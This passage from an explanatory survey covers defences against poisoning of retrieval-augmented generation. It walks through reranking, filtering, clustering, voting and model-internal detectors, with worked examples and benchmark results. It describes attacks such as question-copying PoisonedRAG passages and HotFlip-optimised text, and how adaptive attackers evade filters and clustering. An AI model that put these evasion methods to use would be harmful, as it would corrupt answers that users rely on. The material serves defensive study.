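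4. Reduce the scores of older documents, by one percentage point for each month past a set age. Without this step, recent reports would be at a disadvantage because fewer documents have had time to build on them.
5. Add the average score of the authors' earlier documents, and rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1.

For each question, the system retrieves by similarity twice as many passages as it needs, then keeps the half with the highest authority scores. Jia and colleagues chose this over a weighted sum of similarity and authority, in which a prestigious document could displace a more relevant one. The language model also receives the authority scores, with instructions to take them into account.

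On MS MARCO questions with one to five poisoned documents each, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. The dataset has no dates or authors, so this test couldn't use steps 4 and 5.

The researchers also built a collection of about 300 excerpts on hacking groups and asked five questions, each targeted by ten poisoned passages. The system answered four correctly. One was about Cozy Bear, which the poisoned passages linked to China instead of Russia. The best of those passages had an authority score of 0.31, compared with 0.92 for Wikipedia. For the fifth question, the similarity search returned only poisoned passages, and the model declined to answer because none had much authority.

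In another test, an attacker published a blog post saying that a web domain was harmless, then used the domain to spread malware. Without AuthRank, the language model repeated the claim. With AuthRank, it responded that it didn't know. But a correct warning from an unknown researcher would also have had a low score if it had been the first post about the domain, and the model might have given the same response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem but didn't measure how often AuthRank suppresses accurate new reports.

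They also assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the authority scores. An attacker who knew about them could publish a false report and then several others that build on it, much as spammers built link farms. The five passages that PoisonedRAG adds for each question already support one another's claims.

### Multiplying similarity by trust

A simpler method gives each type of source a fixed weight. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a passage's similarity score by the weight of its source:

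$$\text{score}(q,p) = s(q,p)\times\lambda(\text{source of } p)$$

Their weights include 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news and 0.40 for user posts. The table applies them to the question about tap water in the imaginary town of Norvale, with invented similarity scores.

| Passage | Source weight | Similarity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False user post that copies the question and says the water is safe | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
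| Accurate user post with a laboratory test that found contamination | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Last year's government report, from before the contamination | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| News story about water bills | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The top two passages by similarity alone are the false post and the accurate one. With the weights applied, the top two are an outdated report and a story about bills. If the system returns three passages, the third is the false post, and the accurate one is still missing.

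The resident with the laboratory test can't fix this by writing more clearly. A cosine similarity is at most 1, so a user post can score at most 0.40. Any government passage with a similarity above 0.44 therefore outranks every user post, however well the post answers the question. Weights that are closer together would give both unknown sources and the attacker a better chance.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their weights with ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of them misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. They judged relevance by topic, not source, so the gain suggests that the relevant documents in this collection tended to come from highly weighted sources. The weights had much less effect on the misleading documents, which fell from 16 to 14 of the 50 top-five places. The number of misleading documents fell for four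 questions and rose for two.

That small improvement occurred when labels correctly identified the misleading documents as user posts or AI-generated text. Documents with false labels were harder to suppress, so the operator, not the document's author, has to assign the labels. Some systems also combine source reliability with other checks. ReliabilityRAG, for example, searches for contradictions among the retrieved passages.

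### Combining dense and lexical rankings

An operator can also require a passage to do well under two different scoring rules. A common way to combine BM25 with a dense retriever is reciprocal rank fusion, which uses a passage's position in each list:

$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{dense}}(p)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{BM25}}(p)}$$

Here *r* is the passage's rank in a list, and a passage missing from a list gets nothing for that list. Using ranks avoids comparing BM25 scores, which can be any size, with cosine similarities.

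Suppose each list contains 20 passages. An attacker's gibberish ranks first in the dense list but shares too few words with the question to enter the BM25 list, so it scores 1/61, or 0.016. A passage that ranks twentieth in both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, so it ranks higher. The attack on Contriever by Zhong and colleagues would probably have this problem, because none of its optimised passages reached BM25's top 20.

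The protection depends on how much the two lists overlap. If seven passages appear in both, they all outrank the gibberish, and a system that returns five passages leaves it out. If only two appear in both, the gibberish can take third place. If the lists share no passages, it ties for first. Overlap is likely to be smallest when good answers use different words from the question, which is the case dense retrieval was meant to help with.

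Copying the question into a false passage defeats fusion because the copy contains the question's exact words and is close to it in embedding space. If the passage ranks first in both lists, it scores 2/61, or 0.033, the highest possible score. Fusion makes optimised text less effective but can rank copied text highly. An attacker who knows the question and the fusion rule can also put the question's words into the passage and optimise the rest against the encoder.

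Combining the two scores can raise or lower ordinary accuracy, as Karpukhin and colleagues found with their weighted sum.

### Rewriting the question

Many systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before searching. Rewriting could make copied questions less effective as an attack, because it changes the wording the attacker has to match. Goyal and colleagues tested whether it also reduces retrievers' bias toward short passages, answers that appear early, literal matches and repeated names.

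They compared plain rewording with two methods in which a language model first writes a passage that might answer the question. HyDE searches with that passage's embedding instead of the question's, while Query2Doc adds the passage to the question. The table first gives the average size of the *t*-statistic over six retrievers and the four biases. It then gives how often three of the retrievers ranked the passage with the answer first on the test that combines the biases.

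| Query used for the search | Average *t*-statistic | RetroMAE, combined test | Contriever, combined test | COCO-DR, combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.72 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded question | 4.02 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 18.0% |

Rewording reduced the average *t*-statistic the most but hardly helped on the combined test. The *t*-statistic is the average difference in score divided by its standard error, so noisier scores can lower it even if the average difference stays the same.

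Suppose a retriever scores short passages an average of 0.05 higher than long ones over 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The *t*-statistic is 7.1. If noise from rewording doubles the standard deviation, the statistic falls to 3.5, although the average difference is still 0.05.

To check for this, Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly the retrievers' scores correlated with the features behind each bias. Rewording weakened the correlation with passage length by 10%, but strengthened those with literal matching, answer position and repetition. They conclude that rewording mainly masks the biases by adding noise. HyDE and Query2Doc seem to reduce some of the biases themselves. Both cut the correlation with length by about half, and they cut the correlation with literal matching by 20% and 36% respectively. But every method made the scores more sensitive to repeated words, which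 an attacker can easily add.

The effects also depended on the retriever. HyDE nearly doubled COCO-DR's average *t*-statistic but raised its success on the combined test tenfold, so one measure can worsen while the other improves. The highest success on the combined test was 26%, also with COCO-DR, after the researchers trained the language model on the original document behind each test pair. An operator could do this only if they already knew which document contained the answer.

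Attackers can adapt even to a method that weakens these biases. If the system searches with a passage that a language model wrote, an attacker can ask a similar model the same question and imitate its answer.

### Training against difficult examples

Training retrievers on more false or manipulated passages might make them better at resisting such passages. An encoder learns most from hard negatives, which are wrong passages that score almost as high as the right one. Suppose the right passage about a drug's dose scores 0.80, a passage about football scores 0.10, and a copy of the right passage with the wrong dose scores 0.78. With a temperature of 0.05, the contrastive loss is below 0.000001 if the football passage is the only negative, so training barely changes the encoder. Adding the wrong-dose passage as a negative raises the loss to 0.51, so training pushes the encoder strongly to separate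 the two doses.

Training on hard negatives can make ordinary search worse, because the passages closest to a question are also the most likely to contain a correct answer that nobody labelled. Treating such a passage as a negative trains the encoder to rank a correct answer lower.

Adversarial training goes further by generating negatives that exploit the encoder's current weaknesses. For an encoder with parameters θ, the goal is

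$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ L(\theta;\,q,\,p^{+},\,a)\Bigr]$$

For each question, an attack program searches for the passage *a* that causes the largest loss *L*, and training then adjusts the encoder to reduce that loss. The cycle has to repeat because the adjusted encoder will have different weaknesses.

The search for *a* makes this slow. Li and colleagues' faster version of HotFlip took 15 minutes per passage. At that rate, making one passage for each of 100,000 training questions would take nearly three years on one machine. Developers can use weaker attacks to save time, but the encoder may then remain vulnerable to stronger ones.

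Copied questions are much easier to generate. A developer could train the encoder on passages that consist of a question followed by unrelated text, which should teach it to give less weight to the copied question. But legitimate help pages also begin with questions, and this training might lower their ranking too.

The dense retriever trained on NevIR to handle negation became worse at ordinary search. Cao's method avoids retraining. It measures how much each number in the embedding helps to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation, and gives the helpful numbers more weight.

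For example, suppose a sentence has the embedding (4, 2, 1), its paraphrase (4, 0, 1) and its negation (4, 2, −1). The paraphrase has a cosine similarity of 0.900 with the sentence, and the negation 0.905. Doubling the third number in all three embeddings changes the similarities to 0.91 and 0.67, so the paraphrase is now clearly closer.

On simple negations, the method raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 77.3% to 81.9%. It lowered the correlation between their similarity scores and human ratings from 86.6 to 85.7. A harder test combined negations with antonyms and offered three candidates, so guessing would score 33%. Accuracy rose from 59% to 75% after the method learned from 1,000 examples of the same kind. Weights learned from the simple negations raised accuracy on the harder test by only 2.4 points.

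In these tests, the encoders chose between a few sentences, which is much easier than searching a corpus. Cao suggests using the new weights only for tasks where negation matters, so a search system would need to recognise queries that depend on negation.

### Ranking health pages by correctness

The Health Misinformation Track tested whether systems ranked correct information above harmful misinformation. It ran from 2020 to 2022 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessors judged whether web pages were useful, correct and credible, for questions such as whether a treatment helps with a disease.

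The main measure compares a system's ranking with two others, one listing helpful pages from best to worst and one listing harmful pages from most to least harmful. The score is the ranking's resemblance to the helpful list minus its resemblance to the harmful list.

A simplified version uses only the first two results. Suppose a system returns the best helpful page followed by the most harmful one. Its first result matches the top of the helpful list, an overlap of 1, and its first two results include one of the two best helpful pages, an overlap of 0.5. These average 0.75. For the harmful list, the overlaps are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. The system scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and it would score −0.5 if the order were reversed. The actual measure covers many more results and gives the top ones more weight.

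A system that ranks helpful and harmful pages equally well scores about zero, even if its results are relevant enough to score highly on ordinary relevance measures.

Vera, the top system in 2020, used one model to rank pages by relevance and another, trained on labelled health documents, to predict whether a page was helpful or harmful. Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, who describe the system in *Vera* (2021), also found that rerankers trained only for relevance on MS MARCO could promote harmful pages.

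Vera's success shows that a ranking can take correctness into account when the subject has labelled examples. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the harmful pages were ordinary web misinformation, not written to fool Vera. A classifier that learned from past medical claims may also have little basis for judging a new one.

In 2024, TREC's Lateral Reading Track focused on helping people judge news articles for themselves. Systems suggested questions a reader should ask about an article and found documents that could answer them.

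### A defence against generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is harder to counter by checking facts, because an edited page can make the same claims as the original more persuasively. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called GEO Defender. It trains a reranker to lower the rank of pages that GEO methods have rewritten, and gives the answering model written advice about which sources to use.

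The training data pair each rewritten page with its original and with another relevant page. The reranker learns to place both above the rewritten one. To limit other changes, Li and colleagues compare the probability π that the trained reranker gives page *d* with the probability π₀ from the original reranker:

$$r(q,d) = \log\frac{\pi(d \mid q)}{\pi_0(d \mid q)}$$

A negative *r* means training has lowered the page's rank score. Suppose the original reranker gives a rewritten page a probability of 0.50, the original page it was rewritten from 0.30, and the other relevant page 0.20. After training, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. The rewritten page's *r* is −0.92, and both honest pages have an *r* of 0.47. Training penalizes any difference between the honest pages' *r* values so that it doesn't reorder them.

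The written advice starts as a set of notes. A second model revises them while the answering model works through sample questions, comparing the answers that succeed with those that fail. An answer fails if it ignores useful honest pages or relies on a rewritten one. The final notes go into the answering model's instructions, so an operator can use them with a closed commercial model.

The researchers built GEO Defender from 36 examples and tested it on 616 cases. Each case had ten candidate pages, one of them rewritten, and the reranker passed five to the answering model. Without a defence, an average of 50.3% of answers from five language models used the rewritten page as a source. GEO Defender reduced this to 6.2%. A perplexity filter left it at 50.0%, which fits the earlier finding that such filters score text from a language model as normal.

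The results for GPT-5.5 show the two parts of the defence separately. The last column compares the use of honest pages with their use when no page had been rewritten.

| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed instruction to watch for manipulated sources | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Trained reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written advice only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
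| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The trained reranker alone provided most of the protection, and the answers used more honest pages than without a defence. Adding the advice halved the remaining attacks but made the model less likely to use honest pages.

Four of the seven GEO methods in the test were absent from the training examples, and the defence still worked well against them. That is encouraging, but those methods weren't designed to defeat the defence. An attacker who could query the defended system might find a style of rewriting that its reranker doesn't detect.

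The defence also targets rewriting whatever the reason for it. Li and colleagues say that manipulation differs from ordinary optimisation in intent, and they describe the rewritten pages as factually consistent with the originals. A shop that honestly improves a confusing description could therefore lose its place along with a manipulative competitor. The main comparison leaves out how often the answers used each page before its rewrite. If they used it often, a fall to 6.2% would remove visibility the page had earned as well as the advantage from rewriting.

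### When authors respond to the ranking

Each of these rules gives authors something new to imitate. Link counts led to link farms, and TrustRank gave spammers a reason to seek links from reputable sites. A search operator should therefore consider both how well a rule ranks today's pages and what authors will write once they learn it.

The usual theoretical standard is the probability ranking principle, which is to rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant. This is sound for a fixed set of pages under standard assumptions. *The Probability Ranking Principle Is Not Optimal in Adversarial Retrieval Settings* (Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2015) uses game theory to prove that the principle can be suboptimal when authors change their pages to rank higher. In some cases, adding randomness to the ranking serves users better overall.

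An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of people searching for the Norvale ferry want its timetable and 30% want to know whether it carries bicycles. Two authors each write one page and want as many visits as possible. Every searcher visits the first result if it is relevant. A page on one subject has a relevance of 1 for that subject and 0 for the other, and a page on both has a relevance of 0.8 for each. The table gives an author's share of all searchers under two rules. One rule puts the most relevant page first and breaks ties at random. The other picks the first result at random from pages with a relevance of at least 0.8.

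| Author's page | Rival's page | Most relevant first | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable only | Timetable only | 35% | 35% |
| Both subjects | Timetable only | 30% | 65% |
| Timetable only | Both subjects | 70% | 35% |
| Both subjects | Both subjects | 50% | 50% |

When the most relevant page comes first, each author gets more visits with a page about the timetable, whichever of these pages the rival writes. So both write one, and people with bicycles find nothing. The average relevance for all searchers is 0.70. Under the random rule, each author gets more visits by covering both subjects, and the average rises to 0.80. A page about bicycles alone wouldn't attract more visits under either rule.

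The random rule helps only because the authors change what they write. If they couldn't edit their pages, and one page covered the timetable while the other covered both subjects, putting the most relevant page first would average 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the random rule.

The example also assumes honest authors who compete for visits. Someone spreading a false claim may not care about serving more searchers, and the random rule would sometimes rank a false page first once its relevance reached 0.8. Under the usual rule, the page would rank first only if it scored higher than the best honest page.

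## Filtering and cross-checking retrieved passages

An operator can still remove a false passage after the ranking and before the language model reads it. By then the system has five or ten passages to examine instead of millions, so it can run slower tests. It is hard to find a property that distinguishes false passages from genuine ones. Researchers have tried improbable wording, suspicious resemblance between passages, and an unusually strong effect on the answer. Voting doesn't require such a property, and it limits how much any one passage can change the answer.

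### Improbable wording

A perplexity filter has a language model estimate how probable each token in a passage is, given the tokens before it. For a passage of *n* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr)^{-1/n}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. Replacing the last token with one of probability 0.001 raises the perplexity to 20. The filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a set limit.

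*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of passages with the small language model GPT-2. Ordinary passages from Natural Questions scored 143. Passages optimised with HotFlip scored 989 against Contriever and 5,726 against ANCE, but only 113 against Multilingual E5. Passages with a copied question scored 119, and passages from a language model trained to write retrievable text scored 74. A perplexity limit low enough to catch the passages from the trained model would also remove much ordinary text.

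Short stretches of gibberish can evade the filter too, as GASLITE's ten-token endings mostly did. Suppose a 95-token passage has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds five tokens with a probability of 0.00001 each. The perplexity of the whole passage rises only to about 31.

### Masking the words that raise the score

Instead of averaging over every word, a filter can examine only the words that do most to raise the similarity score. GMTP, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, introduced, works as follows:

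1. Calculate how strongly each token affects the similarity score, using the encoder's gradient, and select up to ten of the most influential tokens.
2. Hide each of these in turn and have BERT, a small language model, estimate the probability of the hidden token from the words around it.
3. Average the five lowest probabilities.
4. Remove the passage if this average is less than a tenth of the usual value for relevant passages.

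With DPR on Natural Questions, the average was about 29% for relevant passages and below 0.1% for adversarial ones, so a limit of around 3% separates them easily. GMTP removed nearly all the adversarial passages in three attacks. One of these, AdvDecoding, chooses words for fluency as well as similarity. A perplexity filter caught 55% of its passages on Natural Questions, 62% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS MARCO, while GMTP caught them all. However, AdvDecoding used only five different passages, so GMTP's perfect score covers little variety.

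RAGMask, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, also hides words but doesn't check how probable they are. It retrieves more passages than the system needs, hides one short stretch of a passage at a time, and recalculates the similarity score. If hiding a stretch lowers the score by more than a set amount, it deletes that stretch. It then reranks the shortened passages and keeps the top-ranked ones.

RAGMask deletes text whose removal sharply lowers a passage's similarity score. For example, if an attacker puts a copied question in front of a shoe advertisement, the passage might score 0.80 with the question and 0.15 without it. RAGMask would then delete the question, and the advertisement would drop out of the results. RAGPart, by the same researchers, splits a passage into fragments, embeds them separately and averages several combinations, so an attacker's words in one fragment have less influence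 on the result. Both methods made four kinds of attack less successful at getting passages retrieved.

### Why fluent false text passes

In those tests, the attacks tried to promote randomly chosen passages that had nothing to do with the question. A false passage about the question's subject is much harder to remove. For the question about whether the Norvale ferry carries bicycles, the best genuine passages scored 0.78 and 0.61. A false passage that scores 0.84 with the copied question might still score 0.70 without it. If the genuine scores didn't change, RAGMask would move the false passage from first place to second, and the language model would still read it.

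Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can identify a document stating, for example, that the capital of France is Berlin. This is true of defences that use only similarity, because the false sentence resembles the question as closely as the true one does. GMTP has a related weakness, because it looks for words that don't fit their surroundings and a well-written lie contains none. Kim and colleagues say they haven't tested it on unoptimised false information. They used the version of PoisonedRAG with optimised wording, which is less natural than a copied question.

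FilterRAG looks for another trace of the attack, the heavy repetition of words from the question and the intended answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, have a small language model answer the question from each passage separately. They then calculate

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{occurrences in the passage of words related to the question or answer}}{\text{number of different words in the passage}}$$

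and discard passages with a density of 0.2 or more. A false account with 30 different words and 12 matching occurrences scores 0.4, while an encyclopedia paragraph with 80 different words and ten matches scores 0.125. But "The Norvale ferry carries bicycles" scores 0.8, whether or not it is true. The rule penalises direct answers, and an attacker can lower the density by adding harmless sentences.

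### Agreement that helps and agreement that hurts

A filter can also compare the retrieved passages with one another. GRADA, a reranker from 2025, builds on the observation that an adversarial passage often resembles the question more than it does the genuine passages. It treats each passage as a point in a graph, links passages by their similarity, and lets well-connected passages raise one another's scores, much as PageRank does with web pages.

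A simplified version scores each passage by its average similarity to the other four. Suppose four genuine passages have a similarity of 0.7 to one another and 0.3 to a single false passage. The genuine passages average 0.6 and the false one averages 0.3, so the false one ranks last. If three of the five passages are false, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the other similarities stay the same, the false passages average 0.6 and the genuine ones 0.4, so the false passages rank first.

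GuardRAG starts from the opposite suspicion, that a tight group of passages may all come from one attacker. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, measured distances between embeddings for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The false passages were an average of 0.38 apart, while genuine passages were 0.68 apart. The program uses this difference in three steps:

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of five, and keep only one copy of near-duplicates.
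2. Measure each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and put a threshold in the middle of the largest gap. Then group the passages that lie within the threshold. If it comes out too high, leave all the passages separate.
3. Among groups of at least three, remove the one with the highest suspicion score.

For a group *C* of passages, the suspicion score is roughly

$$S(C) = \frac{\cos(\mathbf{q},\boldsymbol{\mu})\,\log(|C|+1)}{\sigma}$$

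where **μ** is the average embedding of the group and σ the average distance from it. A group therefore looks suspicious if it is relevant, large and compact.

In one example, the question was what an international football federation had voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Five false passages gave the answer "World's Best Defender", and one genuine passage gave the correct answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper". The false passages had nearest-neighbour distances of up to 0.36, and the next distance above that was 0.61, which put the threshold at 0.49. GuardRAG grouped the five false passages and removed them, which left the language model with enough information to answer correctly.

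Another question was which county the town of Macungie is in. The threshold was 0.70, and GuardRAG grouped five false passages with four true ones and removed all nine. The model still gave the right county, presumably from its training data, since the only remaining passage was irrelevant.

GuardRAG's developers tested it against the version of PoisonedRAG that copies the question, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. With GuardRAG in place, the attack's average success rate across six language models was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO, though the rate for Llama-2-7B on MS MARCO was 20%. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 77% to 87% of the time against Llama-2-13B and 23% to 40% against GPT-4o, depending on the dataset.

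GuardRAG removes passages only in groups of three or more, so it never removes a false passage that stands alone or in a pair. CorruptRAG was effective with a single passage per question, which this filter cannot remove.

### Leaving out one passage at a time

RAGuard judges a passage by what happens to the answer without it. (An unrelated 2025 defence has the same name.) Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, first train the retriever to rank synthetic false passages lower. Then a second layer asks the language model for an answer using all *k* passages and for another with each passage left out. For passage *i* it calculates

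$$A_i = (1-s_i) + \lambda\,\max(0,\Delta H_i)$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the cosine similarity between the answers with and without the passage, Δ*H*ᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed, and λ is 0.5. The program removes the passage with the highest score.

Suppose the model's answer is "The Norvale ferry takes no bicycles." Removing one passage changes the answer to "Bicycles are allowed" and lowers the model's uncertainty by 0.4. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.3, the passage scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. A passage about the ferry's history scores about zero, because removing it changes nothing.

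But a true passage can behave in nearly the same way if it is the only one that answers the question. Removing it may also change the answer completely and give the passage a score of 0.7 or more. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge such false alarms. The uncertainty term is meant to help, since removing good evidence should usually make the model less certain.

On Natural Questions, the second layer reduced measured attack success to zero. But few attacks had succeeded without a defence, because the success rate was only 3% to 10% and each condition had between 33 and 190 queries that the researchers could attack. They also tested at most one false passage per question and didn't use PoisonedRAG. If two passages make the same false claim, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and both score close to zero. Kumar and colleagues call this the method's central weakness and propose removing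 passages repeatedly, but they haven't measured whether that works.

### Signals inside the answering model

An operator who runs the language model can inspect its internal calculations instead of comparing finished answers. For example, attention weights record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. A filter can add up the weights for each passage and remove one that receives far more than the others. If five passages receive 62%, 12%, 10%, 9% and 7% of the attention, the filter would remove the first. But that passage may be the only one that answers the question, so heavy attention alone is weak evidence of an attack.

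Sparse attention can also limit the damage from a malicious passage without identifying which passage is malicious. In sparse attention, the model ignores some connections between parts of its input, and a designer can block the connections between retrieved passages. One passage then can't affect how the model interprets another, though the model still combines them when it writes the answer.

TRACE, described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses the language model's gradients to measure how tokens in the retrieved passages influence its output. It first calculates which tokens in each passage most affect the probability that the model will begin its response with "Yes, the answer is:", ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same influential word or phrase appears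 in at least four of the five passages, TRACE repeats the calculation, this time measuring which tokens most affect the probability of that word or phrase. It raises an alert if the passages again share influential tokens.

With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test of 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. TRACE measures whether passages make the model more likely to produce the same words, and genuine passages that agree also have this effect.

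These methods need access to the model's parameters or internal states, which providers of closed commercial models don't usually give. An operator using such a model through an API can still compare answers, as RAGuard does, or filter the passages beforehand.

### Isolation and voting

RobustRAG limits the effect of false passages without identifying them. It has the language model answer from each passage separately, so that a false passage can't affect the answers drawn from the others. It then collects keywords from the separate answers, discards the less frequent ones, and has the model write a final answer from those that remain.

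A simple vote shows what this kind of isolation can guarantee. Suppose each passage supports at most one answer, and the answer with the most votes wins. On the clean corpus, answer *A* has *n*ₐ votes and its closest rival *B* has *n*_b. An attacker can replace at most *m* of the passages. In the worst case, every replaced passage had voted for *A* and its replacement votes for *B*, which leaves

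$$n_A - m \quad\text{votes for } A \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_B + m \quad\text{votes for } B$$

*A* still wins if *n*ₐ − *m* > *n*_b + *m*, which is the same as

$$n_A - n_B > 2m$$

Each replacement can shift the margin by two votes, because *A* loses one and *B* gains one. The leading answer is therefore safe when its margin exceeds 2*m*. The same formula applies to new passages, because each one that enters the top *k* pushes another out.

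Suppose seven of ten retrieved passages support the right answer, two support a wrong one and one gives no answer, so the right answer leads by five votes. An attacker who replaces two passages can at worst narrow the vote to five to four, but replacing three can make the right answer lose by four votes to five.

| False passages among the ten | Worst case from 7–2 | Worst case from 10–0 |
|---|---|---|
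| 1 | 6–3 | 9–1 |
| 2 | 5–4 | 8–2 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 7–3 |
| 4 | 3–6 | 6–4 |
| 5 | 2–7 | 5–5 |
| 6 | 1–8 | 4–6 |

Voting across retrieved passages fails once most of them support the same false answer. The result looks like an ordinary consensus, so a system that relies on the vote count will report the false answer with confidence. In a system that retrieves five passages, PoisonedRAG can supply all five, which makes the vote for the false answer unanimous.

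The guarantee is also weak for obscure questions. If only two of ten passages answer a question and the other eight don't, the margin is two and the formula doesn't guarantee protection against even one false passage. In practice the attacker's text would probably displace some of those eight first, but three false passages would still outvote the two true ones. The guarantee also only keeps the answer from changing, so if most of the genuine passages are wrong, the answer stays wrong.

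Isolating passages can fail when a question requires facts from several of them. For example, one passage may name a film's director and another the director's birthplace, so neither alone shows where the film's director was born. Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise RobustRAG for assuming that each passage is sufficient by itself and that the retriever finds enough good ones.

ReliabilityRAG compares the passages' claims and looks for the largest set that doesn't contain a contradiction. It builds a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins any two that contradict each other. If six passages say the ferry carries bicycles and four say it doesn't, the six form the largest set with no lines between them. The method also favours passages with a higher search rank, which it treats as a sign of reliability. That is reasonable where rank reflects reputation as well as relevance,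 but in a plain dense retriever a passage can rank first by copying the question.

### What independent tests found

Developers choose the conditions in which they test their own defences, so results from other groups are especially useful. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested seven existing defences against 13 attacks and concluded that none gave robust protection. The table shows some of their results on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. In the table, "PoisonedRAG" refers to the version that copies the question, and "CorruptRAG" refers to the version that a language model rewrites.

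| Defence | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG success | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 83% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 27% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% | 89% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 68% |

The perplexity filter did not help, as the earlier measurements would suggest. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model reasons about its sources, helped only a little against these two attacks, but much more against attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer.

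TrustRAG is an exception to the pessimistic verdict, since none of the 13 attacks succeeded against it more than 6% of the time on this dataset. It removes dense clusters of passages, then has the model combine the remaining text with its own knowledge. The second step probably matters a great deal. In the PoisonedRAG test, false passages made up 96% of the retrieved passages, yet the system still got 68% of answers right. With so little genuine text available, it must have relied largely on what GPT-4o-mini had learned in training.

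RobustRAG's improvement probably came from the model's own knowledge too, since there were too few genuine passages to outvote the false ones. That knowledge includes many of the facts in an encyclopedia but not a company's travel policy, so these defences may be much weaker on private documents.

In the CorruptRAG test, nearly all the retrieved passages were false, so the benchmark evidently added several per question. TrustRAG's good result therefore doesn't show that it can stop a single CorruptRAG passage, which would not form a cluster for it to detect.

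RobustRAG's results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions vary so much between studies that no single figure describes its strength.

| Test | Success without a defence | Success with RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 31% |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 80% | 54% |
| Jiao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 40% | 30% |
| Jiao and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | 80% | 76% |

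The tests used different answering models, numbers of passages and versions of the attack. GuardRAG and RAGuard came out after the benchmark, so it neither supports nor contradicts their results, but it is a reason to wait for other groups' tests before relying on a figure such as 0.8%.

Adding more texts with the correct answers, rather than filtering, was one of the most effective changes in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions of each dataset this way, one with a medium addition and one with a large one. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with the medium addition and 3% with the large one. CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and 20%, respectively. An operator can't do this for every possible question, but could for important ones, such as a drug's dose or the procedure for changing a supplier's bank details.

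### Attackers who know the defence

A filter can work well until attackers write passages designed to evade it. Jiao and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on GuardRAG, using HotpotQA and Llama-2-13B. The weaker attack succeeded on 6% of questions, compared with 76% without GuardRAG. The stronger attack, which used full knowledge of GuardRAG, succeeded on 23%, compared with 77% without it. GuardRAG still removed 72% of the false passages in the stronger attack, but only 64% of the answers were correct.

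GuardRAG was clearly still useful under those conditions. But the attack success rate was several times higher than in the ordinary tests, and the researchers tried only two adaptive attacks. An attacker might find a better one, so 23% is not an upper limit.

AdvDecoding selects fluent words, which in effect makes it an adaptive attack on perplexity filters, and the filter missed 38% to 79% of its passages. The masking filters have been tested less against adaptive attacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested theirs with the language model that writes fluent retrievable text, but they trained it to beat the encoder, not the defence. They argue that an attack adapted to RAGPart would need embeddings of unusual length, which an operator could detect, but they did not test this.

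An attacker can also choose how many passages to add. Voting tolerates a few false passages but fails when they are the majority. GuardRAG needs at least three in a group, and RAGuard works best against one. Combining defences could cover more of these cases but would also remove more genuine text. If two filters each independently remove 11% of genuine passages, together they remove about 21%.

### False alarms, lost accuracy and cost

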